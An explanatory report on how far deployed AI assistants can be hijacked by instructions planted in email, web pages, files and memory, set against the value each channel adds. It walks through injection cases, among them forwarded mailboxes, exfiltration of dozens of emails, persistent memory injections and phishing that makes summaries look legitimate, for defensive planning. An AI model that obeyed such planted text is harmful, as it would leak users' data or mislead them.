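# Deciding what a deployed AI model may read: capability gained against exposure to injected instructions

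## How text that a model reads can act as an instruction

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. By itself it can draw only on what it learned in training and what its user types, so companies now give models ways to search the web, open files, read a mailbox or look things up in a firm's document store. A channel is any route by which text or images reach a model during use. A connector is a link that lets the model read from another service or act in it. The deployer is whoever decides what the model may read and do. This can be a product company, an office's software administrator, or one person who clicks "allow" when an assistant requests access to a mailbox.

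Channels make a model more useful, but they also let people other than the user put text in front of it, and the model may act on that text as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, the prompt being the text that a model receives. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, an explainer for the public, compares it to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away secrets. Early chatbot conversations were between one person and one model, but conversations now include material from many sources, and some of it comes from people who wish the user harm.

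Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's forty new emails. One, from a stranger, contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address. The user has not seen that sentence. The assistant should mention the odd request in its summary, but a hijacked assistant would forward the mail.

### One stream of text

When a model writes a reply, it can take into account only what is in its context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", distinct from the far larger body of text that the model learned from.

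In the inbox case, the window fills in stages. The software first adds the assistant developer's standing rules about tone, permitted tasks and available tools, then the user's request. The model writes a short piece of text that the software recognises as a call to the mail connector. The connector fetches the forty messages, the software appends them to the window, and the model runs again. The window now holds the developer's rules, one line from the user, and several thousand words by forty correspondents, all in a single sequence of tokens (units about the size of a word or part of a word). The model's task is to continue that sequence.

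Retrieval works in much the same way. When a user asks about company policy, for example, software searches a document store for passages that look relevant and pastes them into the context window before the model answers, so whoever wrote those passages has in effect written part of the prompt.

The context window keeps filling throughout a session, which is one continuous run of the model with a single context. The stranger's email may therefore still be there when the user asks for something unrelated ten minutes later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks partly by how long they last. Some take effect at once, and others persist from turn to turn until the session ends. If the assistant keeps a long-term memory, an injection can also be stored there and take effect in a different session weeks later.

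Developers do label the parts of the stream. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, every message has a role that records whether it came from OpenAI, the developer, the user, the model, or a tool such as the mail connector. The application sets the role, so the sender of an email cannot change it. OpenAI's rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority, and the model should ignore any instruction in them unless someone of higher rank has told it otherwise.

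One of OpenAI's worked examples is similar to the inbox case. A user pastes in an article and asks for help with an email about it, but the pasted text ends with a request to search the user's mail for sensitive data and forward the results. OpenAI wants the model to draft the email, point out the stray request, and send nothing unless the user asks again. If a model always behaved this way, the stranger's message would be harmless.

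### Why the labels do not bind

Other software has solved a problem that looks very similar. Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL, and many older sites built those commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL into a name field could make the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

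The programmer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), hoped for the same cure for language models: one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note calling this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture. The difficulty is that a language model processes every token the same way, whereas a database engine handles commands and data differently, which gives engineers a distinction to enforce. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Role labels are part of that text, so they change the prediction, often by a lot, but don't enforce a separation between instructions and data.

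In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role labels affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each label and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from that activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the labels' effects. The researchers then applied the classifiers to text whose style and label disagreed. The classifiers identified text that sounded like a user's request mostly as user text, even under the tool label. They argue that style and label feed the same internal signal, and that style tends to have the stronger effect when the two conflict.

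If that is right, the stranger does not need to forge a label, because the model already treats an order worded like a user's as having some of the user's authority.

The reason a model refuses also matters. A model that kept track of where text came from would ignore the forwarding order however it was worded, because it came in an email. A model that has only learned what attacks usually look like may refuse familiar versions and obey a new one. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely mostly on learned patterns. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is consistent with this, acknowledging that the company's released models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere.

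The software around the model can make the problem worse. Chu observes that agent systems typically feed a tool's output back into the context without explicitly marking how much to trust it, so text from the least trusted party looks authoritative.

A strict ban on obeying outside text would not suit users either, because they often want a model to act on what it reads. A user who says "Answer whatever Amy is asking" chooses to make Amy's email a partial instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells the assistant to follow the security steps on a company wiki, where an intruder has added steps that would weaken the security of the company's accounts. The user did delegate authority to that page, and no label can settle whether the model should follow the added steps. OpenAI wants the model to recognise that no IT department would ask for them and to check with the user before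 going further.

Opinions differ on how much better models can get at resisting prompt injection. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing. OpenAI's security staff are more hopeful about the long run. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), they expect a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would, but add that relying on this will not always be feasible or affordable.

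The two positions disagree less than they seem to. Human clerks also have no hard boundary between instructions and data, yet most don't wire money to every stranger who asks. Without that boundary, a stranger's email to a model may still usually fail, but nobody can guarantee that it will, and the stranger can send a thousand variations.

### From a translation trick to forged office mail

The first public examples were close to jokes. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence it was translating told it to write something else. The next day Willison named the attack prompt injection and explained that it mattered because programmers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Goodside's example was direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the text into the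 system. The harm is often small. As Willison (2023) later observed in *Prompt injection*, there is no crisis if the output goes only to the person who played the trick.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped the assumption that the attacker is the one typing. In what they called indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model will read while working for someone else. The attacker needs no access to the system and can put the instructions on a web page that the model is likely to find, or in an email to an address whose messages it reads.

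The team built a mock assistant that could search, fetch pages, read and send email, consult an address book and save notes to a memory. In one demonstration, a poisoned email led the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, where other people's assistants might read it. In another, the assistant saved part of an injection to its memory. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, and then it came under the injection's influence again. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, a live product that could read the page open in the user's browser. Text hidden in a page made it try to get the user to reveal their real name. The mock assistant ran on prepared content and had no access to real systems, so these demonstrations show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would happen.

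That same spring, Willison asked what a hobbyist's voice assistant, which read email aloud and sent replies, would do with a message ordering it to forward the most interesting recent mail to an attacker and then delete the evidence. He wrote the order as one of the assistant's own lines, in the format the developer had taught it to use for commands. Ye and colleagues described this kind of borrowed authority three years later.

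The same thing has since happened in a commercial product. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, relays a case in which a user asked an email assistant only to summarize recent mail. One untrusted message caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form the attacker controlled. The company treated it as a serious incident and issued a fix.

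In early attacks, someone could edit a Wikipedia article to include a direct instruction to any AI system that read it, and models would often comply. According to OpenAI, models have become less vulnerable to this, and the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering, in which an attacker gives people a plausible reason to do the wrong thing.

The company's example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a staff meeting, with a friendly opening and a list of mostly dull, believable action items. One item is a request to find an employee's name and address in the inbox. Further down, the email claims that the assistant is already authorised to submit such details to a compliance system, but it never tells the model to disregard its rules.

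This makes filtering harder. A filter can look for phrases that try to override instructions, but catching the staff-meeting email would require knowing that the meeting never took place and that the compliance system belongs to a thief. OpenAI likens the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI's answer borrows from customer service, where firms expect some callers to fool their staff, so they cap the refunds any one employee can give.

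OpenAI describes attacks it has seen on its own products, but cruder methods are still in use. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each message contained a password-protected attachment, an ordinary lure for the human reader, and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the inbox. The instructions could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent, so that the user would open it. This matters for the inbox case because such an attack can succeed even if the assistant cannot forward anything, as long as the user trusts its summary. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was.

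### The deployer's choice

Each channel that a deployer opens lets the model do more and lets more people write to it. An assistant needs access to a mailbox to summarise the morning's email, but that access also exposes it to text from anyone who has the address. A calendar, a shared drive and a web browser would each make the assistant more useful, and each would add its own set of possible authors, some easier to trust than others.

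To do damage, an attacker needs both a way to influence the model and a model ability worth misusing, which OpenAI's engineers call the source and the sink. Researchers measure how often attacks work by the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker achieves the goal. This rate depends a good deal on how hard the attackers tried.

David C thinks a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the risk left over after every precaution. OpenAI's milder advice to users is to give an agent access only to the data a task needs, and to set it specific tasks instead of telling it to review the inbox and do whatever seems necessary. That works well for holiday research, which an assistant can often do without being logged in to anything. It helps less with the inbox summary, because the assistant has to read the same inbox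 that the stranger can write to.

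## What exposure means: who can write to a channel and how far its text is trusted

Exposure is the extent to which people the deployer does not trust can place text in front of the model and influence what it does. For example, a published email address takes mail from anyone, while some internal accounts accept messages only from colleagues. An assistant with the same model and permissions could run on both inboxes, but an attacker would find the public one much easier to exploit.

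Six questions bring out how exposed a channel is:

- Who can write to it? Anyone with the address can write to a public mailbox. On a typical company wiki, only staff can edit.
- What does writing cost? Sending an email costs almost nothing. Breaking into a colleague's account to send it from there takes skill or money.
- Can the writer aim at one victim? An email goes to a person the attacker has picked, whereas text on a web page reaches whoever happens to load it.
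- Does anyone filter the content? A spam filter or a moderator may remove planted text before the model reads it.
- How long does the text last? An email may matter only on the morning it arrives. A page in a document store can turn up in answers for years.
- What authority does the system give it? Software can present text as the developer's rules, as the user's request, or as material to look at.

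The number of people who can write to a channel and the trust placed in its text often imply different levels of exposure. Few people can edit a company wiki, but employees tell their assistants to follow it, so an intruder who gains edit access has more influence than a stranger who sends an email. A deployer who counted only the possible writers would rate the wiki as safer than it is.

Exposure is separate from vulnerability, which is whether the model obeys planted text, and from impact, which is what the model can do if it obeys. Each can change while the others stay the same. OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 model showed better resistance to direct prompt injection, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A deployer who switches to a more resistant model reduces vulnerability, but the same people can still write to the mailbox.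 Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, tie impact to the agent's tools and permissions, since a hijacked agent acts with the user's authority. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail reduces impact but doesn't change the stranger's access.

### How much authority a text has

Authority is hard to determine because users often grant it implicitly as they work. For example, a programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually expects it to follow the project's notes for contributors, even though these reach the model as tool output. OpenAI therefore asks the model to consider how much the user probably knows about a text and controls it. An AGENTS.md file (instructions for coding assistants, kept with a project's code) deserves more trust than a text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

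Text can also have authority over some matters but not others. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer lets a customer's saved preferences set the assistant's style but not the substance of its behaviour. The preferences include a polite closing phrase and an order to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should use the phrase and refuse the discount.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes believing a text from obeying it. Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of an unreliable website, but it should treat instructions in either as information. Believing a text can still do harm even if the text gives the model no instructions, as when an invoice with a false account number misdirects a payment.

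Both companies describe the authority that text should have. Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that the authority models give a text depends partly on how it sounds, so text with no assigned authority may still have some in practice. This gap is a vulnerability that a deployer cannot close by relabelling the channel.

### Biba's model: corruption through reading

Computer scientists worried about trusted software reading untrusted material long before language models existed. In the 1970s the US Air Force wanted a computer that people with different security clearances could share, and most of the theory dealt with keeping secrets from leaking. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written by Kenneth Biba, deals with sabotage instead. It compares attacking a program to attacking a person, either with a knife or by secretly poisoning their food. Corrupted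 data is like the poison, because the program damages itself by using it.

Biba's model divides a system into subjects, which are running programs, and objects, which hold information, such as files. Each has an integrity level, roughly a grade of trust. The strict version has three rules:

- A subject may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as its own.
- A subject may write only to objects at its own level or below.
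- A subject may call on another subject only at its own level or below.

Together, the rules on reading and writing stop information from passing from a less trusted object to a more trusted one. Suppose a program copies text from file A to file B. It can read A only if A is at least as trusted as the program, and it can write to B only if B is no more trusted than the program, so B is no more trusted than A. If another program then copies the text from B to C, by the same reasoning C is no more trusted than B, and so on along a chain of any length.

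The low-water-mark version permits the reading and lowers the reader's level afterwards:

new level of subject = the lower of (its old level, the level of what it read)

The level never rises again, and the rules on writing and calling still apply. A looser version, the ring policy, lets a subject read anything and keep its level. It still forbids writing to a higher level, but each program has to check for itself whether what it reads is sound. MITRE recommended the strict version.

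### One stranger's email under each rule

Suppose the deployer assigns a high trust level to the user's files, the calendar and the service that sends mail, and a low one to an email from a stranger. The assistant starts at the high level because it acts for the user.

Under the strict policy, the assistant cannot open the email, so it never reads the instruction to forward the user's mail, but it also cannot summarize the message for the user.

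Under the low-water mark, the assistant's level drops when it opens the email. The model may well be deceived by the email's order and call the sending service, but the system refuses the call because the service now ranks above the assistant. The assistant can still write a summary to a low-level file for the user to read and judge.

This works only because the deployer rated the sending service highly. Biba's rules let a subject write to anything less trusted than itself, and an attacker's address ranks at or near the bottom. If the deployer had rated outgoing mail as a low-level connection, even the demoted assistant could forward the whole mailbox without breaking a rule. Biba's model protects against sabotage, so a deployer who also wants to stop leaks needs a separate secrecy rule.

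Under the ring policy, the assistant keeps its level after reading the email and can still send. Safety then depends on the assistant recognising the order as illegitimate. The same is true of any assistant whose only safeguard is its model's training. MITRE expected someone to verify the programs that did such checking, but here the model doing the checking is the one the email is meant to influence.

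The principle of least privilege, which computer scientists had set out by 1975, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. An assistant asked to summarise mail would get permission to read mail but not to send or delete it, so it could not obey a stranger's email telling it to do either. It could still give the user a misleading summary.

Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to match the user's current purpose, so that a creative-writing request, for example, would not let it delete files. But in the inbox, when the user asks for a reply to Amy ten minutes later, the agent regains permission to send email while the stranger's message may still be in its context window.

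The idea of a confused deputy comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about the company's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both its home directory and the customer, and it had no way to specify which it was using.

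In the inbox example, the assistant has the authority to send email to an address the stranger chose. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. A user who wanted a summary would give the assistant capabilities only to read the forty messages and to display text. The stranger could still put any address in an email, but that would not give the assistant a capability to send anything there.

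Tymshare had first tried a simpler fix, in which the compiler declared whose authority it was using for each action. This would work poorly with a language model, because the stranger's email could influence what the model declares.

Hardy also noted that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. A deployer who adds a connector to a working assistant can cause the same kind of failure without changing the assistant's instructions.

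*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later gave the first formal definition, for programming languages, of freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to the integrity of information flow. The inbox example shows the connection, because the attack requires both a stranger's text and the user's authority to act on it.

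### Hard cases

When a company invites an outside contractor to a shared drive, the drive's access list doesn't show everyone who could gain write access, because some people on the list can add others. MITRE warned that access lists give only limited protection where users come and go quickly and share a great deal. The deployer has to count everyone who could obtain access, including people a guest might let in.

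Biba's model also requires a folder's level to be at least as high as that of anything inside it, because someone who can change the folder can replace a trusted file with another of the same name. So if the contractor can reorganise the folder, no file in it deserves more trust than the contractor.

If an attacker takes over a colleague's account, email sent from it passes any check on the sender's name. A measure of exposure therefore has to count anyone who could take over an approved account as a possible writer, however difficult the takeover would be. An approved-senders list helps by making an attack harder, but an attacker who gets into an approved account can choose a victim and exploit the victim's trust in the colleague. Biba's rules do not help here, because they depend on people assigning the right integrity levels, and this email has the wrong one.

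A cached web page is a stored, earlier copy of the page, so later edits to the live page cannot reach the model through it. This reduces the number of people whose text can reach the model and removes one danger that OpenAI describes, in which a user delegates authority to a page and an adversary corrupts it after the user last checked. However, if the copy already contains planted text, that text remains until the software fetches a new copy, even if someone cleans up the live page.

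Files that a user uploads but did not write are easy to misjudge because the user delivers them. If a recruiter uploads a job applicant's CV, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give instructions in the CV the recruiter's authority. Fewer people can reach the model this way than by email, since the applicant depends on the recruiter to pass the file on, but applying for a job takes little effort and applicants can choose which employer to target. Pasted text is harder to handle because it arrives inside the user's own message. OpenAI asks the model to work out where the pasted part begins and ends, and to treat it as a quotation.

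Only the model writes to its saved memory, but what it writes depends on what it has read. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an injection that an assistant saves as a "fact" after summarising a malicious document. The saved text may be in the model's own words, with no sign that it came from a stranger. As in the chain from file A to file C, a saved note deserves no more trust than the least trusted text that shaped it.

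Getting text into memory can be easy. Chu reports an attack that planted text 98.2% of the time using only queries to the system. That figure measures only planting, so it is weak evidence of how often the text later causes harm. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests attacks that carry over from one session to another. Deployers therefore have good evidence that memory can extend exposure, but no standard way to compare how well products contain it. Díaz and colleagues advise isolating each user's memory from other users', and perhaps also separating a single user's memories by context.

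Labelling memory by its least trusted source can steadily lower its trust level. MITRE considered letting the levels of objects fall in this way and judged it a bad fit for a computer system, because careless use would lower everything to the lowest level present. A memory that absorbed one line from every web page would soon be no more trusted than the least trusted page.

### Can an assistant follow these rules and still be useful?

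Under the strict policy, an assistant acting with the user's full trust could not open a stranger's email, search the open web or read a customer's complaint. Deployers add channels largely so that it can do such things. MITRE accepted that the strict policy would be too cumbersome for some environments and suggested the ring policy for them, though it does not protect against indirect sabotage.

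MITRE also disliked the low-water mark, though it looks like a better compromise. A program could lose the ability to do its work by reading one low-level file, and it could recover only by being restarted. Restarting is much less of a problem for an assistant, because the software can open a new session with an empty context window and restore the assistant's original level. The loss of trust can therefore be limited to one session. A session that reads the stranger's email can no longer send mail, but the next session can.

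This answers the objection for tasks such as the morning summary, which needs no power to send. The software around the model has to enforce the drop in powers, since a hijacked model may not give them up. The new session also has to start without the stranger's text, which can return through saved memory or a user who pastes in yesterday's summary.

Tasks that mix reading and acting are harder. To "answer whatever Amy is asking", the assistant must read Amy's email and then send a reply. If her mail has a lower trust level than the user, the assistant loses the power to reply once it reads the email. The deployer could have the user approve each reply, which takes time, or give Amy's mail a higher trust level and accept that someone may have stolen her account. Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline on which powers an agent may combine, makes that trade-off for a whole session, while systems that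 track trust labels at run time try to make it for each piece of text.

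## What a model gains from each channel

The value of a channel is the improvement in completed tasks when a deployer opens it, given the channels that are already open. Write T(S) for the share of a deployer's tasks that the model completes correctly with a set of channels S. Then:

value of channel c, given S = T(S plus c) − T(S)

How much a channel adds depends on which channels are already open, because channels overlap. If an assistant can already read the staff handbook, a wiki that repeats the handbook adds almost nothing. Channels can also depend on each other. To arrange a meeting with Amy, an assistant needs the mailbox to learn which days she suggested and the calendar to see which of those days are free. The first channel opened adds nothing to this task and the second appears to add everything, so it makes more sense to value them as a pair.

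A channel's value also depends on the deployer's mix of tasks. It can be negative, because reading sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one.

### Search, on settled facts and on changed ones

Web search is the easiest channel to measure, since a researcher can put the same questions to the same model with search on and off. Kale (2025) did this in *Look It Up* with 783 questions about facts settled before the models' training ended. GPT-5 answered 75.5% correctly without search and 90.7% with it. Smaller models gained more because they know less and have more to look up. GPT-5-mini went from 52.3% to 84.6%, about twice GPT-5's gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 33.3 points, compared with 13.7 for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

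These are net gains. Haiku searched on 681 of the questions, and searching corrected 295 wrong answers and spoiled 33 right ones. Search fees came to about a cent per question, so money is rarely a good reason to keep search turned off. However, all four models became overconfident once they could search, which made it harder for users to tell which answers to check.

The gains are larger for facts that changed after training. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts, such as a footballer's new club or a revised drug label. Search made models 27 to 42 percentage points more accurate at judging whether a claim was still true. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, got 23.3% of 103 open questions right without search. With its built-in search, it got 93.5% of such questions right, excluding those it declined to answer.

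Browsing adds less when a strong model writes about well-documented subjects. OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking on FActScore, which checks the individual claims in a longer text, and measured a hallucination rate of 3.7% with browsing disabled and 1.0% with it enabled. Browsing removed almost three quarters of the errors, which amounts to fewer than three claims in a hundred.

Some models also make better use of search than others. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports a small test on French trivia in which a search tool raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 47% to 79%, but the older Llama-3.1-8B's only from 51% to 63%. The paper suggests that the difference may lie in how well each model writes search queries.

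### Hard questions that the model can already answer

Developers often report results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, both with and without tools. In figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' documents, tools raised GPT-5.5 from 41.4% to 52.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 49.8% to 57.9%, and Claude Mythos 5 from 59.0% to 64.5%. Vellum, a software company that reproduces Anthropic's later results, lists a rise from 60.9% to 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, so among these four models, those that scored higher without tools gained less from them.

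Even these gains may overstate what reading adds. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a digest of Anthropic's tests of an earlier Mythos model, the tools included code execution as well as web search. Some of the improvement may come from calculation, which doesn't expose the model to injected instructions.

Tests designed to require browsing have a related problem. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines BrowseComp, a popular set of questions meant to require persistent searching. Without tools, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With tools, they answered about 73% and 70%, so the same channel added 28.5 points to MiniMax M2.5's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

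The researchers then wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old ones, so the models probably scored lower on the new ones because they could no longer rely on remembered answers.

### Mailboxes and company files

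An assistant cannot have learned an unpublished expenses policy or this morning's email in training. On questions about private material, it is much like the models in *LiveBrowseComp*, which could answer almost none of the questions without search. But those questions were deliberately difficult, and the answers were on the public web. The results suggest that access to private documents helps a lot, but they don't show how much it helps with a typical question about company policy.

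*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) compares email use among office workers with and without Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot users spent 18% less time reading email, which saved them more than half an hour a week. They opened nine fewer emails a week and spent a few seconds less on each. They still replied to roughly the same number of conversations, which the researchers take as a sign that they were sorting their mail better rather than neglecting it.

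This comparison measures the effect of Copilot as a whole. Copilot can summarise email and search a mailbox, but it also has other features, and the workers without it had no assistant of this kind. A study of the effect of mailbox access alone would have to give everyone the assistant and connect it to email for only half of them.

The measurements also leave out quality. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a related study, uses hundreds of millions of usage records from Microsoft's products. To protect privacy, the researchers did not see what people wrote, so they could measure how long tasks took but not how well people did them. If a summary left out an important email, the reader would still appear to have saved time.

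### Narrower substitutes

A deployer can often keep much of a channel's value by opening a narrower version of it.

| Full channel | Substitute | Loss of freshness | Loss of coverage | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | Cached pages | Edits since the last fetch | Pages that nobody stored | Little |
| Live access to files | An index that an administrator builds | Edits since the last indexing | Files outside the administrator's selection | The administrator chooses files and updates the index |
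| Open folders | Files that the user uploads | Edits since the upload | Files the user forgot or never knew about | The user finds the right files for every task |
| The whole inbox | Mail from approved senders | None | Anyone writing for the first time | Someone maintains the list |

When a model can already use a substitute for a channel, opening the full channel adds only the benefit that the substitute lacks. Suppose that 5 in every 100 staff questions depend on something that changed after the software cached its pages, and that cached pages work equally well for the other 95. Live browsing can then improve at most 5 answers in 100, even if a test comparing the model with and without search showed a much larger gain. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional high-security setting, limits browsing to cached pages, so its users lose the added benefit of live browsing. A travel desk that checks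 today's fares would lose nearly all the benefit it wanted from browsing.

A store of documents that lacks the answer can be worse than no store. In another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from a search index, leaving only pages that were irrelevant or merely looked relevant. Six models averaged 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% when they searched this index. The test was harsh, but an administrator who lets superseded policies pile up in an index without their replacements creates a mild version of the same conditions.

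Uploads can work better than search when the user knows which page the model needs. Walters and colleagues gave models 50 outdated claims about sport. When Google's gemma-4-31b had to find the relevant page in a list of search results, it endorsed 14 of the 50. When the researchers put the page in the prompt, it endorsed none. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49. But somebody has to find the page first, so while uploading a contract works well for summarizing it, uploads are a poor way to find out which of a firm's contracts expire in March.

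A deployer can also limit search to the short extracts that a search engine displays, though the evidence on this is mixed. Kale built a simple pipeline that always ran a Google search, summarised the titles and extracts of the top two results, and gave the model that summary in place of its built-in search. On 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, GPT-5 scored 90.9% this way and 71.4% with its own search. The other three models improved by similar amounts. This is partly because models that chose whether to search did not do so on 6% to 12.5% of these questions, and got every one of those wrong.

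Walters and colleagues found that 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. In one case, Luna searched once, opened no pages, and wrongly confirmed that someone who had left the job five months earlier was still PayPal's chief executive.

The two results are compatible. Kale chose questions that the top one or two search results should answer, and extracts are often enough for those. Walters and colleagues let the models decide when to read further, so their comparison may partly reflect which questions each model found easy. If a deployer's users mostly ask simple factual questions, two extracts could provide most of the benefit and expose the model to far less outside text, though outsiders still write the extracts.

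How much usefulness a model loses with an approved-senders list depends on whose inbox it reads. An engineer who mostly hears from colleagues would lose little. For a sales team or a press office, responding to strangers is a central part of the job, and the list would block new customers along with attackers.

### Everyday value

Someone deciding whether to open a channel might reasonably distrust all the larger numbers above, because test designers choose questions that models find hard without access. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the designers of its search test looked for questions on obscure subjects and questions that take several lookups. Such questions are useful for comparing how well models search, but they give little indication of how often an ordinary user needs a model to search.

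In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used real questions that people had asked chatbots. They ran the factual ones through three models with and without search and scored the answers for accuracy with an automated fact-checker. With search, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, improved from 0.867 to 0.916. GPT-5.4 rose only slightly, from 0.890 to 0.896, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant.

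This is good evidence that search adds little to a strong model's answers to many everyday questions, but it probably understates the value of search overall. The questions date from 2023 to 2025, so the models may have learned many of the answers in training, and none of the questions were about very recent events. About 60% of the information-seeking questions in the wider collections called for comparison or advice, which the accuracy test did not cover.

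The average gain from a channel can be close to zero even when the gain on recent or obscure matters is very large. A deployer can measure the gain for its own use by comparing results on a sample of real tasks with the channel closed and then open.

### What refusing a channel costs

If the approved assistant cannot do a task, staff may use an unapproved one that can. KPMG says employees use unapproved AI partly because it is faster, easier and less restrictive than their company's official tools. BlackFog, which sells security products, surveyed 2,000 British and American employees (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026), and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option (TechIntelPro, *Shadow AI Risks Rise*, 2026).

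Estimates of how many people do this vary widely. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations, in which up to a third used AI without IT oversight. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees surveyed did work with AI tools they had found themselves. The two surveys measured different things, since some employers allow staff to bring their own tools.

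None of these surveys compares firms that closed a channel with similar firms that opened it, so they cannot show how much unapproved use results from closing a channel. One result suggests that opening more channels would solve only part of the problem. In a Gartner survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026, 88% of those with employer-provided AI also used personal AI tools for work, Dynamic Business reports.

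The effect on security depends on what staff do instead. An employee who pastes a stranger's email into a personal chatbot hands company text to an outside service, but an instruction in that email cannot make the chatbot forward anything if it has no link to the mailbox. Connecting a personal agent to the work mailbox recreates the exposure the employer refused to accept, and the employer's IT staff may not know the agent exists.

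## Evidence on web pages: search, browsing and screen control

Web search is easy to justify because it costs about a cent a question and helps a great deal with recent facts. But more people can write to the web than to any other channel, since anyone can publish a page, and one page often has several authors. A hotel's page on a booking site might combine the owner's description, guests' reviews and an advertisement that nobody at the booking site has read. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, a post from November 2025, counts every embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible carrier of malicious instructions.

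Attackers can't choose a victim as easily on the web as by email, but they can make their page more likely to turn up in a search by writing about something few other pages cover, such as an obscure error message.

### Search results, fetched pages and live browsers

When a user asks an assistant to find a hotel in Lisbon, the assistant's exposure to injected instructions depends on how the deployer has connected it to the web.

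If the assistant can only search, a search engine chooses the pages and the model receives titles and short extracts. A dishonest hotel owner can still write those extracts, but they must be brief, and the page must first reach the top results. The model cannot send anything anywhere, so the most likely harm is a bad recommendation.

If the assistant can also fetch pages, software downloads the page that the model requests, often strips out the layout, and pastes the remaining text into the context window. The model may then read text that people cannot see on the page, such as white letters on a white background. The software normally downloads the page without the user's logins, so the model gets the version that an anonymous visitor would get.

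A live browser lets the model see a page through screenshots or a description of the page's structure, and click, type and download files. Screen control extends this to the whole desktop. If the browser is logged in to the user's accounts, the assistant can book the room, but an attacker who plants an instruction may also be able to use those accounts. Anthropic says browsing carries more risk than other uses because many people can write what the model reads and the model can take many different actions.

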